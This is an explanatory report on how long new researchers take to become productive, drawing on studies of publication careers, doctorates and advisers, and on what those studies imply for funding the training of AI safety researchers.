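# How long new researchers take to become productive, and what this implies for training AI safety researchers

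## What "time to productivity" means and how it is measured

Time to productivity is the time a new researcher takes, from the start of training, to reach a stated research milestone. Most of the evidence comes from academic science, where publication and grant records go back decades. In AI safety, a funder who pays to train an alignment researcher today needs to know when that person will start doing valuable work and whether that will be soon enough.

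Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what the people responsible for them intend, even when those people cannot easily check the systems' work. Some people enter the field through a doctorate. Doctoral students at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which has good records, take about four years to submit a thesis (Lu, Velten and colleagues, 2023, *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*). Others join a mentored fellowship such as MATS, which lasts about three months, with a longer extension for some fellows. Others learn on the job as engineers or research assistants.

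The delay matters more in AI safety than in most fields because AI systems may do much of the research themselves within a few years. If they do, there would be a date after which human safety research no longer affects the outcome. Three extra years of preparation could therefore eliminate most of the value of training an alignment researcher, whereas in chemistry they would usually only reduce it.

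### From first paper to independence

Nobody has a direct measure of valuable work, so researchers who study careers use events that leave a record. These are usually the first paper, the first paper as lead author, the first hit paper (one in the top 5% by citations for its field and year) and independence, when someone starts leading their own projects.

These milestones can fall years apart. Suppose a researcher, Ines, begins a doctorate in 2027. In 2028 she is the third of six authors on a labmate's paper, and in 2030 she publishes her first paper as lead author. In 2034 she publishes a paper that becomes a hit, though its place in the top 5% is not secure until several years later. In 2038 she starts her own group. Her time to productivity is one, three, seven or eleven years, depending on the milestone, so a funder learns very little from a figure given without one. Each date also lags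 the work behind it, because a paper appears months or years after the research starts.

The first paper often comes before the doctorate. Waaijer, Macaluso and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients*, matched people with rare names who earned American doctorates between 1951 and 2010 to their journal articles. In most of the five fields they studied, the median first publication moved from after the doctorate to before it over those decades. Across the whole period, only 25% of the economists and 69% of the astrophysicists had any article in the database.

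Lead authorship is a stricter measure than authorship alone. In most laboratory sciences, the first author did the largest share of the work and the last author supervised it. Lu and colleagues found that, of 2,284 people who finished a doctorate or a postdoctoral post at EMBL between 1997 and 2020, 90% had at least one article from their time there, but only 73% had one as first author. The gap between appearing on papers and leading them can widen as teams grow. In Japanese astronomy, first authors fell from 35% of active authors to 22% between 1996 and 2025, according to *Demographic dynamics of the Japanese astronomy and astrophysics publication community during 1996-2025* (2026).

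A researcher's chance of writing a hit paper depends partly on how many papers they write. At the average hit rate of 5%, a researcher would have to write twenty papers to expect one hit, and many never write that many. Strong groups of researchers have higher hit rates. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior applicants for a large American biomedical grant and found hit rates of 13.3% among those who narrowly won it and 16.1% among those who narrowly missed. Even at 13.3%, a researcher would have to write seven or eight papers to expect one hit.

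Independence is the hardest milestone to put a date on, because it is a change of role and studies use different signs of it. One sign is the first R01, the standard large grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a scientist's own research programme. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) puts the median age at a first award of this kind at 42, or 41 for people whose degree is a PhD. *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce* (Antman, Gorelik and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median wait from PhD to first R01 at that NIH institute doubled from 6 years in 1990 to 12 in 2016. Lu and colleagues instead used becoming a group leader as the sign, and EMBL's doctoral graduates who reached that position did so 6.1 years after their defence on average.

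Both figures include time spent on things other than learning. The wait for an R01 covers postdoctoral training, finding a job, setting up a laboratory, writing an application and waiting for it to be reviewed, so a doubling of that wait does not mean that scientists now learn half as fast. An AI safety organisation that can appoint someone directly as a research lead may avoid some of this delay, but the person will still need whatever time it takes to learn to choose good questions.

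A sign of independence that is easier to measure is the first paper on which someone is last author. A computer can find this in a database of millions of people, but the results can be badly wrong. Zhou and Sun (2024), in *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, applied this measure to 5.8 million biomedical authors and found that 62% seemed to reach independence in the same year as their first publication. They trace much of this to faulty name matching. If a database splits a senior scientist's papers over several profiles, one of those profiles can look like a new researcher who was last author from their first paper. Among authors with an ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves, the rate was still about 40%, compared with 70% for those without one.

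Some researchers therefore use a stricter threshold. *Gender differences in collaboration and career progression in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a physicist's third last-author paper, excluding papers that list authors alphabetically. The change of role is also gradual. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that 70.1% of computer science professors had a larger share of first-author papers in their first three years on the faculty than in the next three.

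### Counting output

Once a researcher has passed a milestone, the next thing to measure is how much they produce. The simplest measure is the number of papers on a CV, and it has become steadily less informative as teams have grown. Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, sets out the arithmetic. If N researchers produce P distinct papers with k authors each, and every author lists every paper, the average CV holds

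(P × k) / N

papers. Suppose 100 researchers write 200 papers with three authors each. The average CV then has (200 × 3)/100 = 6 entries. Now let the same people write the same 200 papers with 4.5 authors each on average. The average CV grows to 9 entries, half as long again, while the group still produces two papers per person.

Fractional counting corrects for this by dividing the credit for each paper among its authors. The simple version divides it equally, so each of five authors gets 0.2 of a paper. Leibel prefers a version that weights credit by author order, since authors rarely contribute equally. It assumes only that contributions decline down the ranking and averages over all the splits consistent with that, so the contributor ranked i among n receives (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n) of the paper. The last author is ranked second, in recognition of their supervising role. On a three-author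 paper, the first author gets 0.61, the last 0.28 and the middle one 0.11.

Leibel applied this to the first ten years of researchers' publishing careers at Western institutions. The main analysis covers 90,735 researchers who began publishing between 1996 and 2015, and the largest variant covers more than 200,000. The changes between those who started in 1996–1999 and those who started in 2011–2014 were as follows:

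| Field | Papers per researcher | Authors per paper | Fractional output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and materials science | +46% | +62% | +8% |
| Earth and environmental science | +39% | +46% | −4% |
| Engineering | +44% | +47% | −3% |
| Health sciences | +40% | +56% | +1% |
| Life sciences | +22% | +39% | −9% |

The three middle figures in the last column are too small to distinguish from no change. Leibel also reran the analysis in 16 versions for each field, varying the database, the rule for credit, the strictness of name matching and the definition of an active researcher. The gain in chemistry disappeared, but the fall in the life sciences remained. No field showed a robust rise.

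So a training programme may not have made anyone more productive, even if its recent graduates list 40% more papers than its early ones. Leibel's finding is only suggestive for alignment research, because the study left out computer science, physics and mathematics. Author lists also don't measure hours of work. If a typical paper now requires more experiments than it did in 1996, each person could be doing more work even though fractional output is flat.

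Citations give some information about whether anyone used the work, but they arrive slowly. *Percentile in Percentile* (2021) compares the citation rank of 7.2 million articles at different ages. Rank after one year correlates 0.72 with rank after ten, and the correlation rises to 0.91 after three years and 0.96 after five. Rank at three years is therefore good enough for judging a large group, but it is less reliable for a single paper, whose rank moves by an average of 8.6 percentile points between its third and tenth years. That is enough to move a paper into or out of the top 5%. Citations also measure attention, which wrong results can attract too. All of these measures miss work that never becomes an indexed paper, such as software, internal results at a company or help given to colleagues, which may be a good part of what a safety researcher contributes.

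### Who is in the sample, and for how long

Even a perfect measure of output can mislead if the people being compared differed before the training. For example, a fellowship might admit 50 of 1,000 applicants, and two years later 60% of the fellows might have a lead-author paper, compared with 20% of the rejected applicants. Some of that gap, possibly all of it, would be a selection effect, meaning that it came from admitting people who were already more likely to publish rather than from the training.

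Regression discontinuity is one way to separate the effect of an award from differences between applicants. Where a programme scores its applicants and admits those above a cut-off, the people just above and just below it are nearly alike, so the award probably caused any sharp difference in their later careers. Wang and colleagues compared 561 narrow winners of grants with 623 near misses, who did not differ measurably beforehand on any of eleven characteristics. They estimate that a near miss raised the probability of permanently leaving the NIH system within ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Such an estimate is causal, but it applies to people near the cut-off and doesn't show how the award affected the strongest applicants.

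A second difficulty in the same study is possible survivorship bias, the distortion that arises when a sample contains only those who remained. The near misses who stayed wrote hit papers at a higher rate than the winners, but perhaps only because the weaker near misses had quit. To test for this, Wang and colleagues removed winners with the fewest hits and the most papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near misses still had a higher hit rate, so departures alone do not seem to explain the gap.

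Few studies check this so carefully. *Survivors in science* (2025) covers only people who started publishing in 2000 and were still publishing in 2020 or later, and it cites an estimate that 29.4% of women and 33.6% of men remain in science after 19 years. If a third of trainees remain and each writes two papers a year, a funder who paid for all the trainees gets two-thirds of a paper a year per trainee. *Quantifying Attrition in Science* (2024), which follows 142,776 scientists who began publishing in 2000 and 232,843 who began in 2010, counts scientists as having left when they stop publishing, even if they moved to a company that doesn't publish its research.

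*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) is an example from machine learning. It tracks a group of scientists through their papers at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, to see what became of those who kept to their old topics when deep learning took over. The number of observations per year fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. If keeping to old topics made scientists stop publishing at these conferences, the papers of those who remained would understate the harm.

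Recent cohorts have had fewer years in which to reach a milestone, a problem known as truncation, so a naive comparison makes them look fast. For example, an EMBL graduate from 2018 could count towards the average time to group leader in 2021 only by becoming one within three years. Lu and colleagues avoided this by counting only people who had defended at least nine years earlier and had become group leaders within nine years. By this measure, the average time rose from 5.2 years for the 1997–2004 graduates to 6.1 for those of 2005–2012. Another remedy is to estimate how much of the eventual output a short window usually captures. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examines research grants from 2011, 2015 and 2020 and finds that early publications are a meaningful signal of a grant's eventual output.

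Averaging only over people who have already succeeded makes the typical wait look too short. Michelson (2022), in *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding*, studied 6,744 American career development awards, which support junior biomedical scientists on the way to independence. The median time to a first R01 was 5.6 years, but this counts only the 46.7% of awards that had led to one by the end of 2020.

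The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet reached a milestone reach it at a given moment, and a hazard ratio compares that rate between two groups. The calculation includes people who still have no grant when the data end, counting them as waiting until that date. Michelson found a hazard ratio of 1.22 for winning an independent research grant among scientists with one to four first-author papers from their award, compared with those who had none. At any given time, scientists in the first group who still lacked a grant were winning one at a rate 22% higher than those in the second. This does not mean that their wait was 22% shorter, or that 22% more of them eventually succeeded. The ratio for one to four last-author papers was 1.99, while papers as a middle author made no clear difference. Michelson adjusted for the type of award, moves between institutions and the institution's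 own record, but these do not capture how able or determined the scientists were, so selection may account for part of these ratios as well.

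## How research output changes over a career

Researchers who study scientific careers long agreed that output typically rises fast to an early peak and then declines slowly. Harvey Lehman made this curve famous in a 1953 book that combined the contributions of scientists, composers, artists and writers. To explain it, the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed that people start with a fixed set of ideas and gradually use it up. Economists tend to explain it through human capital, the skills that a person builds through training and experience and has less reason to renew as retirement approaches. In 1991 Sharon Levin and Paula Stephan reported on American scientists they had followed through several rounds of a national survey. Publications rose and then fell with age in five of the six subfields of physics and earth science they examined, as Yu, Marschke and colleagues recount in *Publish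 or Perish* (2023).

Most of the evidence for this curve consisted of averages over hundreds or thousands of people, so a funder may not be able to use it to predict when a particular trainee will be most productive.

### Most careers do not follow the average

Samuel Way and colleagues checked individual careers in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*. They collected more than 200,000 publications by 2,453 professors at the 205 American and Canadian computer science departments that grant PhDs, and counted years from each person's first faculty job. As Lehman would have expected, the professors' average output peaked after about five years, declined slowly for another five and then stayed level.

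Way and colleagues then took the 1,091 professors who had been on the faculty for 10 to 25 years and fitted two joined straight lines to each one's yearly paper count:

f(t) = b + m₁t, up to year t*

f(t) = b + m₁t* + m₂(t − t*), after year t*

Here b is the person's initial output, t* is the year the trend changes, and m₁ and m₂ are the slopes before and after t*. A career fits the conventional curve if output grows (m₁ > 0), starts to fall within the first ten years (m₂ < 0), and falls more slowly than it grew. Only 20.1% of the careers met these conditions.

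Most careers that don't show the conventional shape are too irregular to show any curve clearly, rather than following a different one. For about two-thirds of the professors, either a single straight line described the career adequately or the fit changed when Way and colleagues moved a few papers into neighbouring years. Among the third with a clear bend, roughly three in five had the conventional shape. With only 10 to 25 noisy yearly counts per person, a gentle bend is hard to detect. The timing of each professor's best year, which can be found without fitting lines, also varied widely. The fifth year was the most common best year, but only 41.9% of professors had their best year within the first six.

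An average can have a shape that none of the people in it have. Suppose three researchers publish the following numbers of papers:

| | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bruno | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Average research output rises quickly and then declines slowly, but individual researchers can follow different patterns. Asha's output never declines, Bruno's never rises and Carla's stays the same, so a funder would be wrong to expect any of them to peak in year 5.

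In *Scientific productivity as a random walk*, Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2023), including three of the same researchers, tried to explain why the average so reliably has the same shape. In their model, a professor's output each year is the previous year's output plus a random change, and it cannot fall below zero. They based the changes on the records of 2,085 computer scientists. Small changes were the most common, and rises were about as likely as falls of the same size, with a slight downward tendency overall.

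In the model, researchers don't get better or worse with age. Average output rises early in a career mostly because nobody can publish fewer than zero papers. Take a professor who published one paper last year. If output goes up or down by one with equal chance, next year's figure is 2 or 0, which averages 1. If it goes up or down by three, next year's figure is 4 or 0, which averages 2. Bigger swings raise the average for people who start near zero, as most new professors do. Later the swings get smaller, so the floor at zero raises the average less, and the downward pull brings it back down.

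One ordinary reason for swings to shrink is that a new professor can go from one student to four in a few years, but hardly anyone goes from four to sixteen. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the model to 22,952 faculty in 12 fields, and the swings narrowed between the last two career stages in every field except history.

The model has some clear failures. Real computer scientists published nothing in 15% of years, compared with 9% in the simulations, and the most prolific were more consistently prolific than the model predicts. Both differences would be expected if some conditions last for years, such as having a large research group or an administrative job. The model shows that chance and shrinking swings are enough to produce the conventional curve, but ability and experience may still play a part.

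In *Universal productivity patterns in research careers*, Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro (2023) grouped the careers of 8,493 Brazilian researchers in 56 disciplines by shape, without deciding in advance which shapes to look for. They found six shapes. The most common was a single peak (39% of researchers), followed by a continuing rise (35%). The rest were steady, falling, U-shaped or wave-like. Fewer than 5% of researchers had the early peak that Lehman described. In the great majority of single-peaked careers, the peak came about 12 years after the doctorate.

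The share of single-peaked careers rose with experience, from 27% among researchers with 10 to 14 years to 65% among those with more than 24. When Sunahara and colleagues looked at only the first 14 years of the longest careers, nearly half of those that ended up with a single peak still appeared to be rising. Many young researchers whose output seems to rise continuously have therefore probably just not peaked yet. Everyone in the sample also held a national fellowship for productive researchers, and people whose output collapsed early would rarely have qualified. The method also smooths each career, which makes broad shapes easier to see than they were in the computer science data.

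### When the best work comes

A safety funder presumably cares less about how many papers someone writes than about whether any of them matter, and the two can change differently over a career. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) identified the most-cited paper of each of 2,887 physicists, counting citations over the ten years after publication. They found that it was equally likely to be any paper in the physicist's sequence of publications, which they call the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won his for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

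Most of these physicists published their best paper within 20 years of their first. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers without changing the publication dates. The best papers in the shuffled careers came at the same times as in the real ones. The timing therefore depended on how many papers people wrote in each period, not on their papers getting better or worse over time. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern in further data on creative careers, including those of film directors and musicians.

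Physicists still differ a good deal in how often others cite them. To allow for this, Sinatra and colleagues proposed the Q model:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives in ten years. A scientist's Q stays the same throughout their career. The project's potential, p, is a matter of luck and follows the same distribution for everyone. If a project has a p of 5, a scientist with a Q of 1.2 gets 6 citations from it and one with a Q of 10 gets 50.

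Luck varies more than Q does. By the paper's estimates, a scientist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations as an average scientist would from the same project, but a project one standard deviation above average in potential gets about 2.6 times as many as an average project. Over many papers, though, luck evens out and the differences in Q remain. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while a physicist with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect a best paper with 250. Doubling their output would add about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

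Q is fairly stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Q differed between the first and second halves of their output by no more than chance would produce. Sinatra and colleagues don't know what determines Q. Education, institution and the size of the field could all contribute, so Q may not measure talent alone.

The random-impact rule has a simple consequence for anyone who is short of time. If a researcher will write N papers and each is equally likely to be the best, the chance that the best is among the first k is

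k / N

Someone who writes 40 papers over 20 years at a steady pace has a 25% chance of writing their best one in the first five years. If they start slowly and write only five of the 40 in that time, the chance is 12.5%. If each paper has a 5% chance of being a hit, any ten papers have a 40% chance of including at least one hit, whether they are the researcher's first ten or last ten.

A programme that gets someone publishing two years sooner therefore adds two years of papers that are, on average, as good as that person's later ones. The rule doesn't cover the time before the first paper, when most of the learning may happen. A first paper may also be good because a supervisor chose the question. Sinatra and colleagues found that the rule still held when they divided credit unequally among co-authors, but that is a weaker test than observing beginners who work without supervision.

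Good papers also tend to come close together. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied 20,040 scientists and found that each person's top two papers were 1.57 times as likely to be back to back as chance would predict. They explain this with a model in which the quality of a person's work rises above its usual level for a while and then drops back. About 90% of the scientists had at least one such hot streak, and most of those had only one. A streak typically lasted 3.7 years and could begin at any point in the sequence of papers. Scientists did not write more papers than usual during a streak.

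This is compatible with the random-impact rule. If a streak starts at random and usually includes the best paper, the best paper will also seem to come at random. Some streaks may just be one good idea that takes several papers to write up. Either way, streaks make short track records less reliable. The median streak takes up about a fifth of a scientist's career, so two fellows with the same long-run ability could look very different after three years if one of them was in a streak.

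### Objections to the random-impact rule

The physicists in the main sample had all been publishing for at least 20 years, had written at least ten papers, and had never gone more than five years without publishing. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that these physicists had survived many rounds of selection. The rule held when they relaxed these criteria, but a researcher who leaves after two papers provides little evidence about whether papers improve over a career.

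Yu and colleagues argue that much of this literature is misleading because some scientists leave research. Suppose one scientist averages 30 citations a paper when young and 24 when older, while another averages 10 and then quits. The average across active scientists rises from 20 to 24, even though the remaining scientist's average fell. In the 5.6 million biomedical articles Yu and colleagues studied, average citations rose and then fell with experience. But when they compared each scientist's papers with their own earlier ones in the same author position, citations fell throughout the career. Papers by the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than those by the most experienced, a difference equal to 65% of the mean.

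If Yu and colleagues are right, a person's early papers are worth more than their later ones, which strengthens the case for starting early. But they also found that the quality of a scientist's best work changed little over a career, which is closer to what the random-impact rule predicts. A training programme's newcomers include people who will leave, and those people's papers are weaker on average, so a cohort of trainees will probably have a lower average Q than the physicists who lasted 20 years.

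The rule may also depend on people's terms of employment. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed American professors for the five years before and after they received tenure (a permanent post). The professors' most-cited papers tended to come before tenure, even among papers on which they were last author. In comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system, the most-cited papers came at random times, as Sinatra and colleagues had found.

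Another objection is that Q may partly reflect luck. Scientists often copy references from other papers' reference lists, so a paper that already has citations tends to collect more. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an extended model of this copying could also explain why some people's papers consistently do well. If so, part of Q would come from earlier citations attracting later ones, and a funder who picked people by their early citations would partly be selecting for luck.

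### How long independence takes

The random-impact rule covers all papers, including those that someone else led. For a safety organisation short of research leads, how long people take before they can direct work themselves may matter more.

*Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) covers the careers of 35,708 physicists. As in their earlier physics study, the researchers define independence as starting with a physicist's third last-author paper, and they count the years to that point from the first publication. The data come only from the Physical Review journals, so a physicist who leads papers published elsewhere will seem to become independent late or never.

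The sample also makes the results a poor guide to how fast people can become independent, because it excludes anyone with a career shorter than 15 years and anyone who became independent within five. If four physicists took 4, 7, 9 and 12 years to become independent, the average would be 8 years, but excluding the fastest would raise it to 9.3. The sample suited the study's aim, which was to examine how typical physicists' co-author networks develop between years 5 and 15, but a funder with little time would most want to know about the people left out.

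The comparisons within the sample are still useful. Physicists whose networks grew while their co-authors increasingly worked with one another were the most likely to become independent. But two of the three groups with this pattern took longer to do so, so habits associated with becoming independent don't necessarily go with becoming independent quickly. These associations may not be causal, since more able physicists may simply attract more collaborators.

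Studies of other fields give a rough range. *Collaboration enhances career progression in academic science, especially for female researchers* (van der Wal, Thorogood and Horrocks, 2021) found that behavioural ecologists took a median of less than ten years from first publication to become a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a research group. This held for both men and women. In computer science, Way and colleagues found that professors' balance of first-author and last-author papers stopped shifting about eight years after they were first hired. The shift began sooner at prestigious departments, perhaps because professors there get students earlier.

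Yu and colleagues cite figures showing that the average age at a first independent NIH grant rose from 37 in 1980 to 42 in 2007. As with the longer wait for a first R01, this does not necessarily mean that scientists now learn more slowly.

### What carries over to alignment research

The large differences in output between people very likely carry over to AI safety research. About 20% of the computer science professors wrote half of the papers. These differences also last. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024) followed 320,564 scientists who had published for at least 25 years. Half of those in the top tenth for output stayed there in the next stage of their career, compared with the 10% expected by chance, and at most 1% moved from one extreme to the other.

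It is harder to say how much of this comes from ability. Zhang and colleagues showed that identical people with random ups and downs would also end up with very unequal totals, so unequal totals alone are weak evidence that people differ in ability. Persistent differences in output are better evidence of real differences between people or their circumstances, but they could come from a good department or a large group of students as well as from ability. Whatever the cause, a training programme faces the same practical problem. If ten fellows' output differed as much as the computer scientists' did, two would write half the papers, and the programme's average would depend heavily on whether it had admitted those two.

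There is much less reason to expect the timing of the academic peak to carry over to AI safety research, since it varies even within academia. Output peaked about 5 years after hiring among North American computer scientists, about 12 years after the doctorate in most Brazilian careers with a single peak, and after 21 to 25 years of experience in Yu and colleagues' biomedical data.

In the United States, the timing of professors' peak output seems to depend in large part on when they get tenure. Tripodi and colleagues found that the output of 12,611 professors climbed steeply until about the year before tenure, whether tenure came 6 or 14 years after the PhD. If experience alone determined when output peaked, early- and late-tenured professors should have peaked at different distances from tenure. After tenure, output fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science,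 but stayed high in laboratory fields, where professors have grants and teams of students and postdocs.

Alignment researchers at companies and non-profits mostly don't face a tenure decision, so funders have no good reason to expect their output to peak in their fifth year. Whether they stay as productive after that may depend more on having a team.

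## What a doctorate adds and when its output begins

Nearly everyone who leads research in academic science first did a doctorate. A doctorate combines several kinds of training that people could also get separately. Students take courses, work on projects under a supervisor, learn to choose their own research questions, and publish their results, which means satisfying reviewers whom neither they nor their supervisor picked.

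American doctoral students usually spend much of their first year or two on courses, while many European students start research almost at once. In laboratory sciences, a student's project is often one part of a larger one. Students may get little practice in choosing questions. *On the shoulders of students?* (Larivière, 2011) cites a survey of 104 graduate students in Quebec, more than 92% of whom had a supervisor who helped define their project. In engineering and applied science the figure was 95%. A student may therefore finish a doctorate with several good papers but little experience of deciding what to work on, which is a large part of a research lead's job.

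### How long a doctorate takes

People who received American doctorates in computer science in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from starting their doctoral programme to finishing it, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering. The other rows below come from NCSES's *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients*. All figures are medians, in years.

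| Field | Since starting the doctorate | Since starting graduate school | Since bachelor's degree | Age at doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 5.7 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 30.4 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 29.3 |
| Engineering | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 30.1 |
| Physical sciences | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 29.3 |
| Psychology | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 31.3 |
| Social sciences | 6.0 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 33.2 |
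| All science and engineering | 5.6 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 30.7 |

The columns differ mainly because many students take a master's degree at another university first, or work between degrees. The time from the start of the doctorate has hardly changed in a decade. NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives a median of 5.7 years for science and engineering overall in both 2014 and 2019.

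These medians cover only people who finished. Larivière found that only a little over half of the students who started a doctorate in health, natural science or engineering in Quebec between 2000 and 2002 had finished by the end of 2007. A funder who paid for ten doctorates should therefore expect fewer than ten graduates after six years.

### Students publish before they graduate

Many science students publish research during the nearly six years of a doctorate. Larivière matched all 27,393 people enrolled in Quebec doctorates between 2000 and 2007 to articles in academic journals. During their doctorate, 63% of students in health research published at least one paper, as did 40% in natural science and engineering, about 10% in the social sciences and 4% in the humanities. Students in health research were almost as likely as their professors to have published during those years, while in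 natural science and engineering, professors were twice as likely as students.

The true shares are probably higher, because some of the students had only just enrolled when the data ended and the database covered conference papers poorly. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so the 40% figure is especially unreliable for that field.

Students also wrote or co-wrote about 30% of all Quebec university papers in health, and a similar share in natural science and engineering. They didn't necessarily do 30% of the research, because Larivière counted every paper with a student author, however many other authors it had. If each of those papers had one student among five authors, dividing credit equally would give students 6% of the output (0.30 × 0.2). Their real contribution could be well above that, since students often do most of the work on the papers they lead.

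Student papers received more citations than other Quebec papers in natural science and engineering, but fewer in health. Larivière suggests that experimental work may depend more on technical skill and curiosity, which students often have, and theoretical work more on knowledge of earlier literature. That could matter for alignment, where some research consists of experiments on language models and some is closer to mathematics or philosophy. But the citation figures are averages over whole papers, so they also reflect the contributions of senior co-authors.

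Among 2,319 people who graduated in 2003 or 2004, Larivière found that those who published more during their doctorate also published more after it. The counts after graduation include only papers with a Quebec address, so graduates who moved abroad can look unproductive. He could not tell whether publishing early helped these students or whether they were more able or better supported to begin with.

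There do not seem to be comparable figures for how soon doctoral students in machine learning publish their first paper. The nearest evidence comes from *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026), which covers natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Among newcomers who started with at least three first-author papers, the share who published mostly at general machine learning conferences rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024. The study gives no estimate of time to productivity, because the three-paper requirement leaves out slow starters and the records begin with a person's first paper rather than with their training.

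Judging newcomers by their citations requires care. Jurgens compared similar papers at different conferences and estimated that a language paper receives 75–118% more citations at a general machine learning conference than it would at a specialist one. Two students who do equally good work could therefore have very different citation counts if they submit it to different conferences.

### Most economics graduates publish very little

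Economists have unusually complete records of what people do after a doctorate. *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics* (Conley and Onder, 2014) studied people who graduated from North American programmes between 1986 and 2000. Six years after their doctorate, the median graduate of the top ten departments had published the equivalent of less than 0.03 papers in the *American Economic Review*, one of the field's most prestigious journals.

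This unit lets economists add up papers from journals of different standing. A paper in the AER counts as one, and a paper in a less prestigious journal counts as a fraction of one. If a journal had a weight of 0.1, a single paper in it would put someone well above the median. So the typical graduate of a top department had published nothing or very little that other economists would consider important.

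*Incentives and the Effects of Publication Lags on Life Cycle Research Productivity* (Conley, Crucini and colleagues, 2011), an earlier analysis of the same graduating years, shows how unequal their output was. About half of the 14,271 graduates never published in any journal listed in the main economics database. Among those who published, the top 20% produced 80% of the output, and the top 1% produced about 14%. That top 20% was therefore only about a tenth of all graduates. Output was much less unequal among the computer science professors in the previous section, 20% of whom wrote half the papers, but they had all already won research jobs.

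Many economics graduates go into consulting, finance or government and have no reason to publish. Publication records alone therefore don't support Conley and Onder's conclusion that even top departments train most of their students badly. If half the graduates chose such jobs, median publication output would be close to zero however good the training was. But some of them may have chosen those jobs because their research was going badly.

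A department's prestige was also a poor guide to how its graduates would do. Graduates at the 85th percentile of their class at Carnegie Mellon had stronger records than those at the same percentile at Chicago, Stanford or Berkeley. But prestige still mattered across a wider range of departments. Conley and colleagues found that, among graduates who published at all, those from the top thirty departments produced more than three times as many AER-equivalent papers as those from other departments.

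How many graduates publish also depends on what their field expects of them. Önder and Schweitzer found that the share of economics doctoral graduates from German, Austrian and Swiss universities with a peer-reviewed paper within six years rose from 18% for the 1991 graduates to 46% for the 2008 graduates. The later graduates' publications were not significantly better.

New economists also look slower than they are because economics journals take so long to accept papers. In a simple model by Conley and colleagues, a new graduate has three unpublished papers and writes one more each year. Journals accept 20% of submissions, and the graduate resubmits the rest elsewhere. If journals take a year to decide, the graduate can expect 0.6 acceptances after one year (20% of three papers) and 4.52 after six. If journals take two years, the graduate can expect none after one year and 2.58 after six,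 which is 43% fewer for the same work.

The main machine learning conferences usually accept or reject papers within a few months, and most researchers in the field put their papers online before then. The economics figures therefore overstate how long a machine learning student would take to publish. Faster publication would not necessarily remove the inequality, though, because slow journals delay papers but are a poor explanation for why half of the graduates never published any.

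### How much advisers matter

Students of productive advisers tend to become more productive themselves, but it is hard to tell how much of this the advisers cause. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2024) counted the papers that about 8,000 economics doctoral graduates of eight elite American universities published in 137 leading journals during the six years after graduation. Students published 0.12 more papers, a rise of about 7%, for each additional paper that their advisers had published on average in the previous five years. Students with at least one adviser in the top 10% for research output published 0.70 more papers.

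These differences could arise even if advisers had no effect. Suppose a department has two advisers, one famous and one obscure, and four students. Whoever advises them, two of the students will write four papers each and the other two will write one each. If the two more productive students choose the famous adviser, her students will average four papers and the obscure adviser's will average one. The department's average will be 2.5 papers however the students are divided.

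Angrist and Diederichs therefore also compared averages for whole graduating classes at the same university as its advisers changed. Advisers' own research still seemed to matter. One additional paper per adviser was associated with 0.16 more papers per student, though this estimate was less precise. Neither the number of students advisers had supervised nor those students' success had a clear effect. When an adviser with exceptionally successful past students moved to a new university, later graduates there showed little sign of improvement. Even the positive result may not be wholly causal, since a university that hires famous researchers may attract better applicants.

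In a 2010 study that Angrist and Diederichs cite, Fabian Waldinger showed that doctoral students became less successful when the Nazi government expelled Jewish and politically suspect mathematicians from their departments at German universities. The students had not chosen to lose their professors, so sorting is a less plausible explanation here. However, losing a department's leading mathematicians is a much bigger change than the difference between two competent advisers.

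An adviser's record is a weak guide to any one student's later output. The statistical models in *Dissertation Paths* explain at most 14% of the variation in students' output, even though they include several facts about the advisers and the student. The strongest predictor was whether the student had published before graduating. Writing papers with an adviser had no clear relationship with later output.

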